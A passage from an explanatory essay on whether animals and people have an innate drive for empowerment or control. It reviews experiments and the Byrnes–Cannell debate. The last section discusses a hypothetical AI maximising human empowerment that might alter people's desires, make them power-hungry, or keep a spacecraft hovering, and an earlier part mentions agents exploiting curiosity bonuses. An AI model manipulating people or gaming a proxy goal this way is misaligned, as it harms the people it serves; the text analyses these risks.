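|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2, $2, $1 | $1.70 | $1.70 | $1.70 | $1.70 |
| $1, $2, $3 | $2.30 | $1.60 | $1.95 | $2.30 |
| $2, $1, $3 | $1.60 | $2.30 | $1.95 | $2.30 |

Mistry and Liljeholm used the second-to-last column as the value of a high-divergence room. When students chose between such a room and a zero-divergence room worth $2.30, their choices did not differ significantly from chance. Mistry and Liljeholm infer that students gave up some money for control. But the last column shows that a student who used the better machine would lose nothing by choosing the high-divergence room.

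When the zero-divergence room was worth $1.60, students strongly preferred the high-divergence room, as anyone interested only in money would. The money was imaginary in both experiments, but it still affected the students' choices.

In 2020, Norton and Liljeholm repeated the task with real payments while scanning the brains of 26 people (*The Rostrolateral Prefrontal Cortex Mediates a Preference for High-Agency Environments*). Participants again chose the high-divergence room more often when they could play in it themselves.

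Norton and Liljeholm then compared three explanations of the choices. One used the average payoff of the machines, one took account of skill (how often the person picked the better machine), and one added a bonus for divergence to the average payoff. When at least one room offered real control, the explanation with the bonus fitted best. It scored 18.7, compared with 21.1 for the explanation that included skill and 22.3 for the average payoff alone (lower is better). In the remaining rounds, the bonus didn't improve the fit.

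Activity in two areas at the front of the brain, the rostrolateral and ventromedial prefrontal cortex, varied with the difference between the rooms in money and divergence combined. This suggests that the brain includes control when it values a place. The result isn't evidence that the brain keeps a separate running estimate of control. Once people were choosing between the machines inside a room, no area's activity varied significantly with the room's divergence.

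All three explanations used the token values from the previous round, so none covered a person who planned for values to change. Yet changing needs are the main reason to expect control to be valuable. *Agency and goal-directed choice* (Liljeholm, 2021) gives the example of someone who is equally hungry and thirsty and must choose a place to stay. A place where one action brings food and another brings water will be better once the person has eaten but is still thirsty. People might have an innate liking for such places, or they might simply foresee the benefit.

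The second possibility doesn't require control to be rewarding in itself. Suppose red and blue tokens are each independently equally likely to win or lose a dollar, and a player learns their values only after choosing a room. A room with two machines that always give red is worth nothing on average. If one machine gives red and the other blue, the player loses a dollar only when both colours are losing ones, which happens a quarter of the time, and otherwise can win a dollar. That room is worth an average of 50 cents per play.

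*Flexible control as surrogate reward or dynamic reward maximization* (Liljeholm, 2022) tested the two possibilities with 120 people online. Token values changed from round to round, could be negative, and appeared only after the person had chosen a room. One model added a bonus for divergence to the expected payoff. In another, the planning model, each colour could be worth anything from −$3 to $3, and the player would then use the better machine. The planning model fitted people's choices best and also earned the most.

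Early work in this area suggested that people value control for its own sake, but the most direct test better supports the explanation that they plan for rewards that may change. The horizon was short because each machine affected only the next token. The people in the 2022 experiment also saw the probabilities as pie charts, so they didn't have to discover how much control they had.

### Choices that make no difference

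Some preferences for choice can't be preferences for empowerment, because the choice has no effect. In 1980 Charles Catania and Terje Sagvolden let pigeons choose between a situation with several working keys and one with a single working key. The pigeons tended to prefer several keys, although every working key gave the same food, so the divergence between the keys' results was zero.

Path entropy would explain this preference, because the pigeon has more actions available, but an inherited liking for alternatives would explain it too. In the wild, a second source of food is useful if the first runs out or a competitor takes it. A pigeon with such a liking would choose several keys without estimating what they do.

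People often behave similarly. In 2011 Lauren Leotti and Mauricio Delgado found that a cue announcing a free choice increased activity in the ventral striatum, an area that responds to expected rewards, more than a cue announcing that a computer would choose, even though the average payoff was the same. However, Mistry and Liljeholm point out that being overruled by a computer may be unpleasant in itself, and that people may pay less attention when they have no choice. In their second experiment, people's preference to play for themselves was weaker when the machines were identical, so it also mattered whether their choice had an effect.

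The liking for choice isn't universal either. When experimenters remove its practical benefits, a sizeable minority of people prefer not to choose.

### Detecting whether actions matter

Romain Ligneul and colleagues studied how people work out whether they have control. In their 2022 experiment, people moved between a few on-screen states by choosing actions, and occasionally had to predict the next state. The next state depended on the action during some periods and only on the present state during others, and the rules changed without warning.

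People's choices and response times suggested that they were comparing two models of the task. The "actor" model predicted the next state from the present state and the action, and the "spectator" model used only the present state. When the actor model predicted better, people acted as if they had control. Activity in the striatum and the medial prefrontal cortex varied with the difference between the two models' prediction errors.

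This is the closest match to the one-step forward-model signal in the previous section, which also subtracts a prediction made without the action from one made with it. The experiment is evidence that the brain can make this comparison from experience, without people seeing a pie chart. The participants didn't choose between more and less controllable situations, so the experiment doesn't show that people find a high estimate rewarding.

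People may use an estimate of empowerment to learn how the world works. Yiu and colleagues, whose work Lidayan and colleagues cite, found that children and adults treated empowerment as a clue to what causes what.

Ligneul and colleagues also found that exposure to inescapable stressors lowered people's later estimates of control, by an amount that depended on their anxiety. Animal research had found a related effect decades earlier.

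### Shocks an animal can stop

In 1967 Martin Seligman and Steven Maier gave eight dogs electric shocks that they could stop by pressing a panel with their heads. Eight other dogs received shocks of the same length, but their panels did nothing. A day later, each dog went into a box where it could escape shocks by jumping over a barrier. Six of the eight dogs whose panels had done nothing failed to escape on at least nine of ten trials. None of the dogs with working panels failed that often, and only one did in a third group of eight that had received no earlier shocks.

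Seligman and Maier concluded that the helpless dogs had learned that their actions made no difference. In 2016 they reversed this explanation because of later experiments on rats. They now think passivity is the unlearned reaction to a long, unpleasant event, and that animals instead learn that they have control.

On the new account, prolonged shocks strongly activate serotonin cells in the dorsal raphe nucleus, in the brainstem, and this activity makes the animal passive and anxious. If the animal has control over the shocks, the medial prefrontal cortex detects this and inhibits those cells. Maier and colleagues tested this by temporarily switching off part of the medial prefrontal cortex while rats turned a wheel to stop shocks to their tails. The rats still learned to turn the wheel, but later they behaved like rats that had been unable to stop the shocks. When the researchers activated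 the same part during shocks the rats could not stop, the rats later behaved as if they had been in control.

These experiments are some of the best evidence that a brain responds to control itself, because both groups received the same shocks. Rats without the prefrontal signal could still end each shock by turning the wheel, but they lost the protection, so relief from the shocks can't by itself explain the protection.

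An animal that ends a shock also learns that it will be safe for a while. Rats that can't stop a shock are less afraid afterwards if a signal marks its end. But the signal's effect seems to be separate from the benefit of control, because it depends on the insula, whereas the benefit of control depends on the prefrontal cortex.

The quantity the animal has to detect is small and specific. Psychologists often use the formula

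ΔP = P(outcome | action) − P(outcome | no action)

which Liljeholm discusses in the 2021 review. For the wheel, the outcome is the end of the shock. ΔP is near one for a rat with control and zero for a rat without it. It needs an estimate for only one action and one outcome, and the relevant horizon is a few seconds, even though the consequences for behaviour can last for days.

ΔP is related to empowerment but is not the same quantity. For the switch that works 90% of the time, with "up" as the outcome, ΔP is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and empowerment is 0.53 bits. A brain could therefore have an innate detector for control over danger without measuring how many different futures it could bring about. The experiments show that control protects animals from stress, but they didn't test whether animals seek control, because the animals could not choose between a controllable and an uncontrollable place.

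### Babies and mobiles

Young babies act more when their actions have effects. In 1969 Carolyn Rovee and David Rovee tied a ribbon from the ankle of babies about ten weeks old to a mobile above the cot, so that harder kicks moved the mobile more. Within minutes, these babies were kicking two or three times as often. Babies who saw the mobile move independently of their kicks did not kick more, so the movement alone did not cause the increase.

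John Watson and Craig Ramey reported in 1972 that babies who could turn a mobile by moving their heads on a pressure-sensitive pillow also smiled and cooed at it. This makes it more plausible that babies enjoy having an effect. The babies practised at home for about ten minutes a day, and their mothers reported the smiling, so the observation is less reliable than a count of kicks.

A simpler explanation for the increase in kicking is that babies like moving objects and repeat whatever they did just before the movement. In 2018 Lorijn Zaadnoordijk and colleagues built a simulated baby that worked roughly this way. It didn't represent its actions as causes, yet it increased the movement of the connected limb more than that of the others, as real babies do. A learned reward therefore explains the usual result as well as an estimate of control does. The effects in these experiments also follow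 almost immediately, so the result doesn't test whether babies act to have a wider range of options later.

More detailed records of movement may be more informative. In a 2023 study, Aliza Sloan, Nancy Jones and Scott Kelso used motion-capture cameras to track 16 babies aged three to four months. They looked at pauses as well as kicks, because a baby can also discover the connection by stopping and seeing the mobile stop too. The babies explored the connection in different ways, and some changed their behaviour abruptly. An abrupt change is consistent with a baby discovering its own influence, but it could also happen because the movements of baby and mobile reinforce each other.

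Some babies briefly kick even more when an experimenter disconnects the ribbon, but the simulated baby did not. A baby that expects its kicks to work might be testing whether they still do. Frustration at losing a reward could also cause the burst, and many animals briefly respond more vigorously when food stops arriving.

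## When an approximation counts as a heuristic reward

The experiments show that brains respond to particular kinds of control, such as the power to end a shock. They don't show whether evolution built in a reward for control in general or a collection of simpler rewards that used to coincide with it. Steven Byrnes and Jacob Cannell disagree about this. *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety* contains Byrnes's argument and Cannell's replies, which Byrnes added before publishing.

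### Byrnes's argument

Byrnes uses "empowerment" loosely, to mean having many future options. He agrees that an adult who deliberately sought options would do many things that people do anyway, such as staying healthy, making allies, learning skills and saving money. But he denies that people have an innate drive for empowerment, because he thinks nobody can realistically compute it, least of all an infant.

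Adults often gain options without knowing how. For example, a bad temper can protect a man because other people learn not to cross someone who is quick to take revenge. But he loses his temper because of his personality, and he may never notice the benefit.

Byrnes also doubts that an animal could judge its options by looking only at its present situation. Someone deciding in the morning whether to carry lock picks has to know where he will be later that day. The picks might get him through a locked door in a city, but they would be useless on a mountain and might get him arrested if the police searched him. A newborn can't even guess its later circumstances.

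This argument concerns knowledge more than calculation. A computer with unlimited speed but only an infant's experience would have the same difficulty, so Byrnes doesn't need a proof that empowerment is intractable. But the argument counts only against objective empowerment. Cannell replies that any estimate depends on what the animal knows at the time, and that a newborn's estimates would concern things like moving its head and making sounds. Byrnes answers that a defender of the drive must then show both that a behaviour is empowering and how the animal came to expect that it would be.

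Byrnes thinks innate rewards come mainly from the hypothalamus and brainstem, which use simple rules to compute them from sights, sounds, tastes and smells. Such rules are useful where trial and error is too dangerous. An animal in the wrong habitat may freeze, drown or meet a predator before it learns anything, so a built-in liking for the look of better places would help it.

Byrnes expects the rules to be simple because the genome has only about 25,000 genes. The superior colliculus, a part of the brainstem that handles vision, is also too small for detailed image processing. Some evidence suggests that in humans it contains an innate face detector, which Byrnes describes as a detector for three dark blobs in a rough triangle. In mice, a similar detector for approaching birds responds to any dark blob that expands in the upper part of the view.

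Byrnes concludes that innate drives are proxies, or simple signals that tended to go with something useful. His main example is fear of heights. One can call it part of an approximation to empowerment, since falling off a cliff takes away a person's options, but one can equally call it part of an approximation to reproductive success, or just say that it stops people from falling. Byrnes sees no benefit in mentioning empowerment, and he warns that people may confuse a drive with the thing it approximates, although the drive can stop tracking that thing in new surroundings.

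### Cannell's replies and what each side concedes

Cannell argues in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* that approximation is "not a dirty word", because nearly everything an intelligent system computes is approximate. He grants that some approximations of empowerment would be bad, but thinks useful systems are less likely to rely on them.

He also gives a reason why exact channel capacity may be the wrong target. Someone at a keyboard could type the secret key to a cryptocurrency account worth billions. Channel capacity counts that outcome as reachable, although the person has no feasible way to find the key. Cannell suggests counting only the futures that an agent could likely bring about with its limited computing power. This is a good reason to prefer a limited estimate, but that estimate would measure something other than channel capacity. Van Rooij and colleagues' advice about heuristics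 applies here too, so Cannell's theory should specify what that other quantity is.

Cannell thinks that infants rely mostly on general signals to learn and act. Prediction errors train the infant's model of the world, while the value of information and of control guides its decisions. At first, an infant doesn't know how to move its own limbs. A reward for controlling the hidden causes of what it perceives could teach it, and the same reward would work whether the hidden cause was the position of an arm or a parent's belief. Children soon find that their parents' beliefs affect much of what happens to them, so they learn to influence those beliefs. Cannell concludes that status-seeking is learned very early and is not innate.

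Byrnes thinks the desire for status is innate, partly because he believes genes account for some of the variation in how much people want it. Cannell replies that genes could instead affect the balance between curiosity and the desire for control, which would change how strongly a child learns to seek status. Heritability alone therefore can't settle whether the desire is innate.

Cannell and Byrnes also disagree about play. Cannell has watched his young cat learn to escape from his dog, and explains this by the cat's dislike of being pinned down, which leaves it few options. This might explain how the cat plays, but Byrnes asks why the animals start play-fighting at all when they could ignore each other. Practice may help an animal in real fights as an adult, but a young animal that has never seen a real fight has no way to know this.

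Byrnes makes a similar argument about movement. He says newborn bats flap their arms constantly and newborn humans don't, although flapping is useless to both at that age. Cannell answers that human arms are shaped differently and that babies flail theirs instead. Neither has direct evidence, and Byrnes acknowledges he hasn't checked whether bats flap if they grow up away from other bats.

Cannell concedes that sexual attraction is innate and that baby mice probably avoid bird-like shadows by instinct. He also finds it reasonable that fully describing the human reward function would take thousands of lines of pseudocode.

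Byrnes asked whether the genome makes people want empowerment, so that they learn to seek status as a means to it, or makes them want status directly because status led to empowerment in the past. Cannell's most important concession was his reply that he mostly meant that people want status directly. This is close to Byrnes's position and hard to reconcile with Cannell's claim that the status drive is not truly innate.

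Byrnes thinks the cortex and several other large parts of the brain are general learning systems. He agrees that an agent could learn to walk from a general reward for control, but he takes newborns' stepping reflex as a sign that humans don't rely on such a reward alone. He also accepts that people have some kind of innate curiosity drive.

### What curiosity implies about innate rewards

In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues review the evidence that curiosity is innate. Hungry rats sometimes explore an unfamiliar place instead of eating, and rats will cross an electrified grid to reach one. Monkeys press a bar to look out of a window. Children explore too soon after birth to have learned that exploring brings food or comfort. The chance to explore also stays rewarding by itself, whereas a learned reward normally loses its appeal unless it keeps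 leading to something like food.

Curiosity is a problem for Byrnes's premise that simple circuits compute innate rewards from the signals available to them. Whether a view is new depends on what the animal has already seen, so the reward has to depend on what the animal has learned rather than on any fixed feature of the view. Evolution could have supplied a rule, such as "reward whatever improves prediction", without supplying the knowledge needed to apply it.

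The premise can still hold if the available signals include some from the learned model. A simple circuit can use one number from that model, such as the size of its latest prediction error, without processing the whole model. It could get a rough signal of control in much the same way, from the difference in error between the actor and spectator models that Ligneul and colleagues described.

A reward for something more specific, such as a friend's approval, would be harder to build on a learned model, because the genome can't determine in advance which cells will represent friends. Cannell's suggested solution, which Byrnes thinks is on the right track, is "correlation-guided proxy matching". A crude innate detector, for example one for human-like shapes, is active at the same times as the learned representation of a person, and this correlation helps the innate circuit find and connect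 to that representation. So a general reward for control might need less innate wiring than a reward for approval.

Curiosity therefore shows that an innate reward for control is possible, but not that evolution produced one. Cannell distinguishes the two drives, although he considers them closely connected. He points out that an untrained agent can't predict what its actions will do, so it has to explore before it can seek control effectively.

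A reward that depends on a learned model can also encourage behavior it wasn't meant to. In the "noisy TV problem", an agent that gets a bonus for unfamiliar sights stays near a source of random events and neglects its task. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) mentions a version of this in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where one such bonus leads agents to seek out danger, behavior known as "dancing with skulls".

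Lidayan, Dennis and Russell analyse such bonuses by treating learning itself as a decision problem, in which the agent's knowledge is part of its state. The value of a state then includes the value of the information gathered so far and of the agent's physical situation. They use this to derive broad conditions that limit the harm from a badly chosen bonus. A bonus based on an accurate estimate of control would not draw the agent to the noisy television, because the agent can't influence the screen.

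### Three kinds of drive

When people say that a drive approximates empowerment, they could mean any of three mechanisms. One is a live estimate, which the brain computes when it needs it from a learned model of its own influence. If Ĉ(s, m) is the estimated control in state s according to the current model m, the reward is simply

R = Ĉ(s, m)

Another is a stored value. The brain, like the critic described earlier, keeps a running average of these estimates for each familiar situation. When the animal has to choose, it looks up the average instead of estimating its control again. A person might dislike windowless rooms because she has been stuck in them several times.

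The third is a cue reward. Evolution supplies a few detectors φ₁, φ₂ and so on, along with a weight for each:

R = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + …

A detector might respond to a steep drop or a loud noise. Neither the detectors nor the weights depend on what the animal can do in the situation.

Only the cue reward is a heuristic reward, because it involves no estimate of control at any time in the animal's life. The same applies to rewards based on simple statistics, such as the variety of an agent's own actions.

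A stored value counts as approximate empowerment only if it was learned from estimates of control. Byrnes says that he likes having money because he has used it to get other things he likes. The value he places on money is also a stored value, but he learned it from rewards other than control.

### Separating control from its cues

In familiar surroundings, cues and control usually go together, so all three mechanisms could produce the same behaviour. An experimenter could tell the mechanisms apart by changing how much control people have while keeping what they see and hear the same, then doing the reverse, and measuring whether the drive changes with control and how fast.

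| Source of the drive | Control changes, cues stay the same | Cues change, control stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Live estimate | Changes as soon as the person discovers the difference | Stays the same once the person knows that control is unaffected |
| Stored value | Changes gradually with experience | May disappear in unfamiliar surroundings, then return with experience |
| Cue reward | Stays the same | Changes at once and stays changed |

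If each experience corrects 10% of the remaining error, a stored value completes 65% of the change after ten experiences and 90% after 22. But a stored value that learns very quickly could look like a live estimate, so a better sign is whether the drive changes for places the person hasn't revisited. If someone hears that a guard has unlocked every door in a building, a live estimate can rise for all the rooms at once, while stored values would normally change only as the person returns to each room.

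The experimenter would also need to rule out other explanations. Fear and interest often fade with repetition, so a comparison group should have the same number of experiences without any change in control. Payoffs should stay equal, because a person who loses control usually also loses what that control could bring.

The experiments in which rats could or couldn't stop shocks met part of this standard, but they varied control over only one outcome rather than a range of possible futures.

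#### A glass floor over a drop

A glass floor keeps the visual cues of height but removes the danger. Suppose a visitor can walk to any of eight places, which gives her 3 bits of empowerment on a solid floor. If she thinks there is a 1% chance that the glass will break wherever she goes, she has 0.99 × 3, or 2.97 bits. A live estimate of empowerment would be almost the same for both floors, so strong fear on the glass would suggest a cue reward. If the fear faded over many visits, the cause could be either a stored value or habituation.

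In the reverse case, a thin carpet covers a hole. A visitor who knew about the hole would walk around it but probably wouldn't feel the same dizziness, because she wouldn't see anything that looked like a drop.

Exact empowerment over a short horizon may not give an agent a reason to stay away from a cliff. From the middle of one side of the 5×5 grid, an agent can reach nine cells within two steps, which gives 3.17 bits. If the wall on that side were replaced by a cliff, a sure-footed agent could bring about a tenth outcome, falling, and its empowerment would rise to 3.32 bits. It wouldn't step off, because the fall would kill it and leave it with zero bits. But it would have no reason to keep back from the edge unless it might slip. Fear of heights makes people more cautious than this, which supports Byrnes's view that the fear is better explained as protection against falling.

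#### A cell with an unlocked door

Suppose a guard secretly unlocks a prisoner's cell. If the prisoner could reach eight places inside the cell and can now reach 64, his objective empowerment has risen from 3 bits to 6. But he still believes the door is locked, so none of the three mechanisms would respond, and an observer couldn't tell from his continued misery which one he has. To find out, the experimenter has to change what the prisoner believes as well as what he can do.

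When the man in the cell tries the handle and the door opens, a live estimate rises at once. A stored value for the cell rises only over later experiences, and the bars and low ceiling continue to trigger any cue rewards. But he might be pleased only because he can now get food or see his family. A better experiment would use a door that led only to places with nothing he wanted. Even then, he might think those places could be useful later. Similarly, planning for changing rewards explained people's choices in Liljeholm's 2022 experiment.

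#### A disconnected controller

A child playing a video game beside an older sibling may be holding a controller that isn't connected. The buttons and moving pictures are the same as in a real game, but the child has no control. If the character moves left or right at random, regardless of what the child presses, five presses in a row will match its movements only about 3% of the time. A live estimate of control should fall within seconds if the child notices the mismatches. If the child keeps happily pressing buttons for half an hour, the pictures, the clicks or the sibling's company are probably rewarding in themselves.

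For the reverse test, the experimenter could give the child a working controller that only moves a plain dot. A child who preferred the dot to a lively cartoon they couldn't influence would show an interest in control.

Cannell describes a related problem for artificial agents. The usual formula for empowerment assumes that an agent can always send any sequence of actions into the world. If someone unplugged the wire that carried its actions, an agent using this formula would still calculate that it had plenty of control. To avoid this mistake, it would need a learned model of itself that predicts whether its commands will have any physical effect.

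#### A mirror

A mirror gives people more control over what they see, but hardly any more over the world. Cannell notes that people find mirrors unusually fascinating, especially in virtual reality. An agent that measured control only by its effect on its sensors might also seek out mirrors, so he recommends measuring control over the state of the world instead.

Suppose a woman can make eight different facial expressions. Without a mirror, she gets almost no information from sight about which one she has made, while with a mirror she gets 3 bits. But she can already feel her face move, so all her senses together give her about 3 bits in both cases. A reward for control over all her senses combined would give her no special reason to like the mirror, but a reward for control over what she sees would.

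An experimenter could show her a recording of her own face, which keeps the cue but removes her control over it. A cartoon face that copied her expressions would give her control without the cue. If she lost interest in the recording but liked the cartoon, this would be evidence that her interest depends on control. But a drive can pass this test and still be a poor approximation to empowerment, because it may reward control over the wrong thing. For example, a brain with this reward might prefer a mirror to a useful tool.

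### The best reward for a limited agent

Both Byrnes and Cannell assume that evolution gave animals rewards other than reproductive success itself. A line of work that began with Singh, Lewis and Barto, in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, makes this idea precise. Their optimal-reward framework separates the goal by which a designer judges an agent from the reward that guides the agent. For animals, natural selection takes the designer's place. The best reward function is

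r\* = arg max over r of E[F(h)]

Here h is the history of an agent that learns from reward r throughout its life, and F(h) is the fitness the agent achieves. The average is over the environments in which the agent might live. One candidate for r rewards fitness directly, for example by giving one point for each child. On average, the best reward does at least as well as this candidate, and it may do better because it can help the agent learn.

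Singh, Lewis and colleagues tested the idea with a simulated agent on a 6×6 grid divided into four rooms. Two boxes stood in two of the four corners, and their positions varied from one life to the next. A closed box normally contained food. To eat, the agent had to open a box and act on the next step, while the box was still half-open. Fitness was the number of times the agent ate.

They tried 54,000 reward functions, which could depend only on whether the agent was hungry and whether each box was open, half-open or closed. In one condition, food appeared only after the first 10,000 steps of the agent's 20,000-step life. The best reward function gave 0.5 or 0.3 for having just eaten, depending on the boxes. It gave −0.01 when the agent was hungry and a box was half-open, and −0.05 in other hungry states. The smaller penalty gave the agent a reason to open boxes before they contained food,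 so it had already learned where to go by the time food arrived.

With the best reward, the agent ran back and forth between the two boxes and ate from both. With a reward based only on eating, it mostly waited near one box. Some other rewards made the agent open the boxes even more often, but then it spent too little time eating.

This result supports Byrnes on one point. The agent seemed to play with boxes for its own sake, but its reward came from a fixed cue, the half-open box, and involved no estimate of control. The experiment doesn't show that cue rewards are better than estimates of control, because none of the 54,000 candidates included one. The cue was reliable because boxes worked the same way in every environment. Only their positions changed, and the agent could learn those during its life.

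In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) asked when a separate reward is useful. In one test, an agent looked for worms at the ends of three corridors and sometimes had to plan eight steps ahead to foresee a meal. They gave agents with shorter planning horizons an extra reward for actions they hadn't taken recently, which made them explore systematically instead of wandering. In some cases, the extra reward helped at least as much as planning two more steps ahead. It didn't help an agent that never planned, or one that could already plan eight steps ahead.

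In another test, the agent couldn't see the worm until reaching it. An agent rewarded only for eating found almost no worms, fewer than one that moved at random, which ate about 6 per thousand steps. With the extra reward for actions not taken recently, the agent ate about 75. An agent that could also keep track of where it had already looked ate about 115.

These results suggest that the best reward for a brain depends on the brain's limits as well as on what would help it reproduce. That reward doesn't have to resemble an estimate of fitness or empowerment. A hungry agent's reward of −0.05, for example, doesn't estimate anything, and is useful only because of how the agent learns from it. Byrnes could take this as a further reason to explain each drive by the behaviour it produces.

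Another test counts against a strict version of his premise about simple circuits. Sorg and colleagues put a dark room in the agent's way. The agent's sensor couldn't distinguish two positions inside the room, so its model of the world was wrong there. An agent rewarded only for eating kept going in and coming out on the same side, and ate about 14 worms per thousand steps. The best reward included a penalty for errors in the agent's model and a small bonus for actions it had rarely tried. With this reward, the agent went around the room and ate about 90, nearly the most possible for an agent that avoided the room.

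The formula for this reward was fixed in advance, but its value depended on a model that the agent learned. Sorg and colleagues also designed it to filter out ordinary randomness. The agent kept a running average of each error, including its sign, and squared only the average. If the agent correctly gives a coin a 50% chance of landing heads, each flip has a squared error of 0.25. But positive and negative errors mostly cancel, so the square of the running average is only about 0.013. A noisy television would therefore add little to this kind of measure.

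A reward can also be partly innate and partly learned. In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis describe a method that uses an agent's experience to improve its reward during its lifetime. If brains did something similar, a drive could begin as a response to fixed cues and later depend on how much control the animal has.

The framework also suggests a way to compare cue rewards directly with estimates of control. Researchers could include both among the candidates, penalize the agent for the time each one takes to compute, and see which leads to the highest fitness. Cannell's view would gain support if estimates of control did better across many environments, especially new ones.

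### An AI that maximises people's empowerment

Byrnes and Cannell also disagree about what their views imply for AI. Cannell proposes that a powerful AI should maximise people's empowerment, because almost any long-term goal is easier to reach with more options. The AI would then not need a detailed model of everything that people value. He expresses the idea as

f(Σ βᵗ P(wₜ)) ≈ f(Σ βᵗ V(wₜ)) as β approaches 1

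Here f is the planning procedure, wₜ is the state of the world at time t, V is how much people value that state, P is how much power they have in it, and β is the discount factor. Cannell claims that plans for power and plans for people's values become nearly the same when both extend far enough into the future. He says this holds for a wide class of values, but it can't hold for all of them. Earlier results on empowerment and later tasks showed that control doesn't help unless it covers the things that matter.

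Byrnes objects that people want options mainly so they can use them. Suppose a woman has a voucher for any one of eight concerts. She has 3 bits of empowerment over her evening until she uses the voucher, and none afterwards. An AI whose goal was always to give her more options later would never favor her going to a concert, and it would have a reason to make her stop wanting to go.

The same could happen to fun and friendship. If they are innate rewards that correlated with empowerment in the past, people still want them for their own sake. An AI that was very good at maximising true empowerment would look for cases where empowerment conflicts with fun or friendship, and then favour empowerment. Byrnes imagines a system of automatic contracts that coordinates people better than trust does. People who used it and no longer felt any friendship might have more options, but he would still consider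 this a terrible result.

Cannell's main reply is that empowerment should stand in only for long-term value, which is why his title includes the word "almost". The AI would also learn what people value in the short term, such as a good meal or an evening with friends, and how they weigh the present against the future. He adds that the AI's idea of humanity should be conservative enough to stop the AI from changing people too much.

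He also suggests having the AI maximise people's empowerment at a fixed date. An AI that maximised their empowerment in 2048 wouldn't care how they used it in 2049. Byrnes agrees that a stable goal like this would avoid the problem of an AI that never lets people use the power they have, but he still worries about what the AI might do before the date. It could make people more powerful by giving them resources, but also by making them hungrier for power. Cannell replies that an AI more capable than humans would create wealth more effectively itself than by brainwashing people to do it.

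One reader of *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* cites an experiment in which an AI copilot helped people land a simulated spacecraft on the moon. With too much weight on the person's empowerment, the copilot kept the craft hovering, because landing would have reduced the person's options. Cannell answers that the game was too short. If fuel were limited and the crew could live on the moon for years after landing, planning for empowerment over a longer horizon would favour landing safely. The reader replies that the right horizon is hard to choose, since a short one makes the AI short-sighted and a long one makes it hoard.

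Cannell's reply about short-term value works well for a meal, but less clearly for friendship, which people want throughout their lives. If the AI's model of human values covers only the near future, whether people still have friends in fifty years will depend on its goal of empowerment. If the model covers those fifty years too, it will cover much of what Cannell wanted empowerment to cover. Byrnes suspects that a good enough account of what else people value would make the empowerment part unnecessary or even harmful. An AI with the goal of human flourishing could still give people more options whenever that helped.
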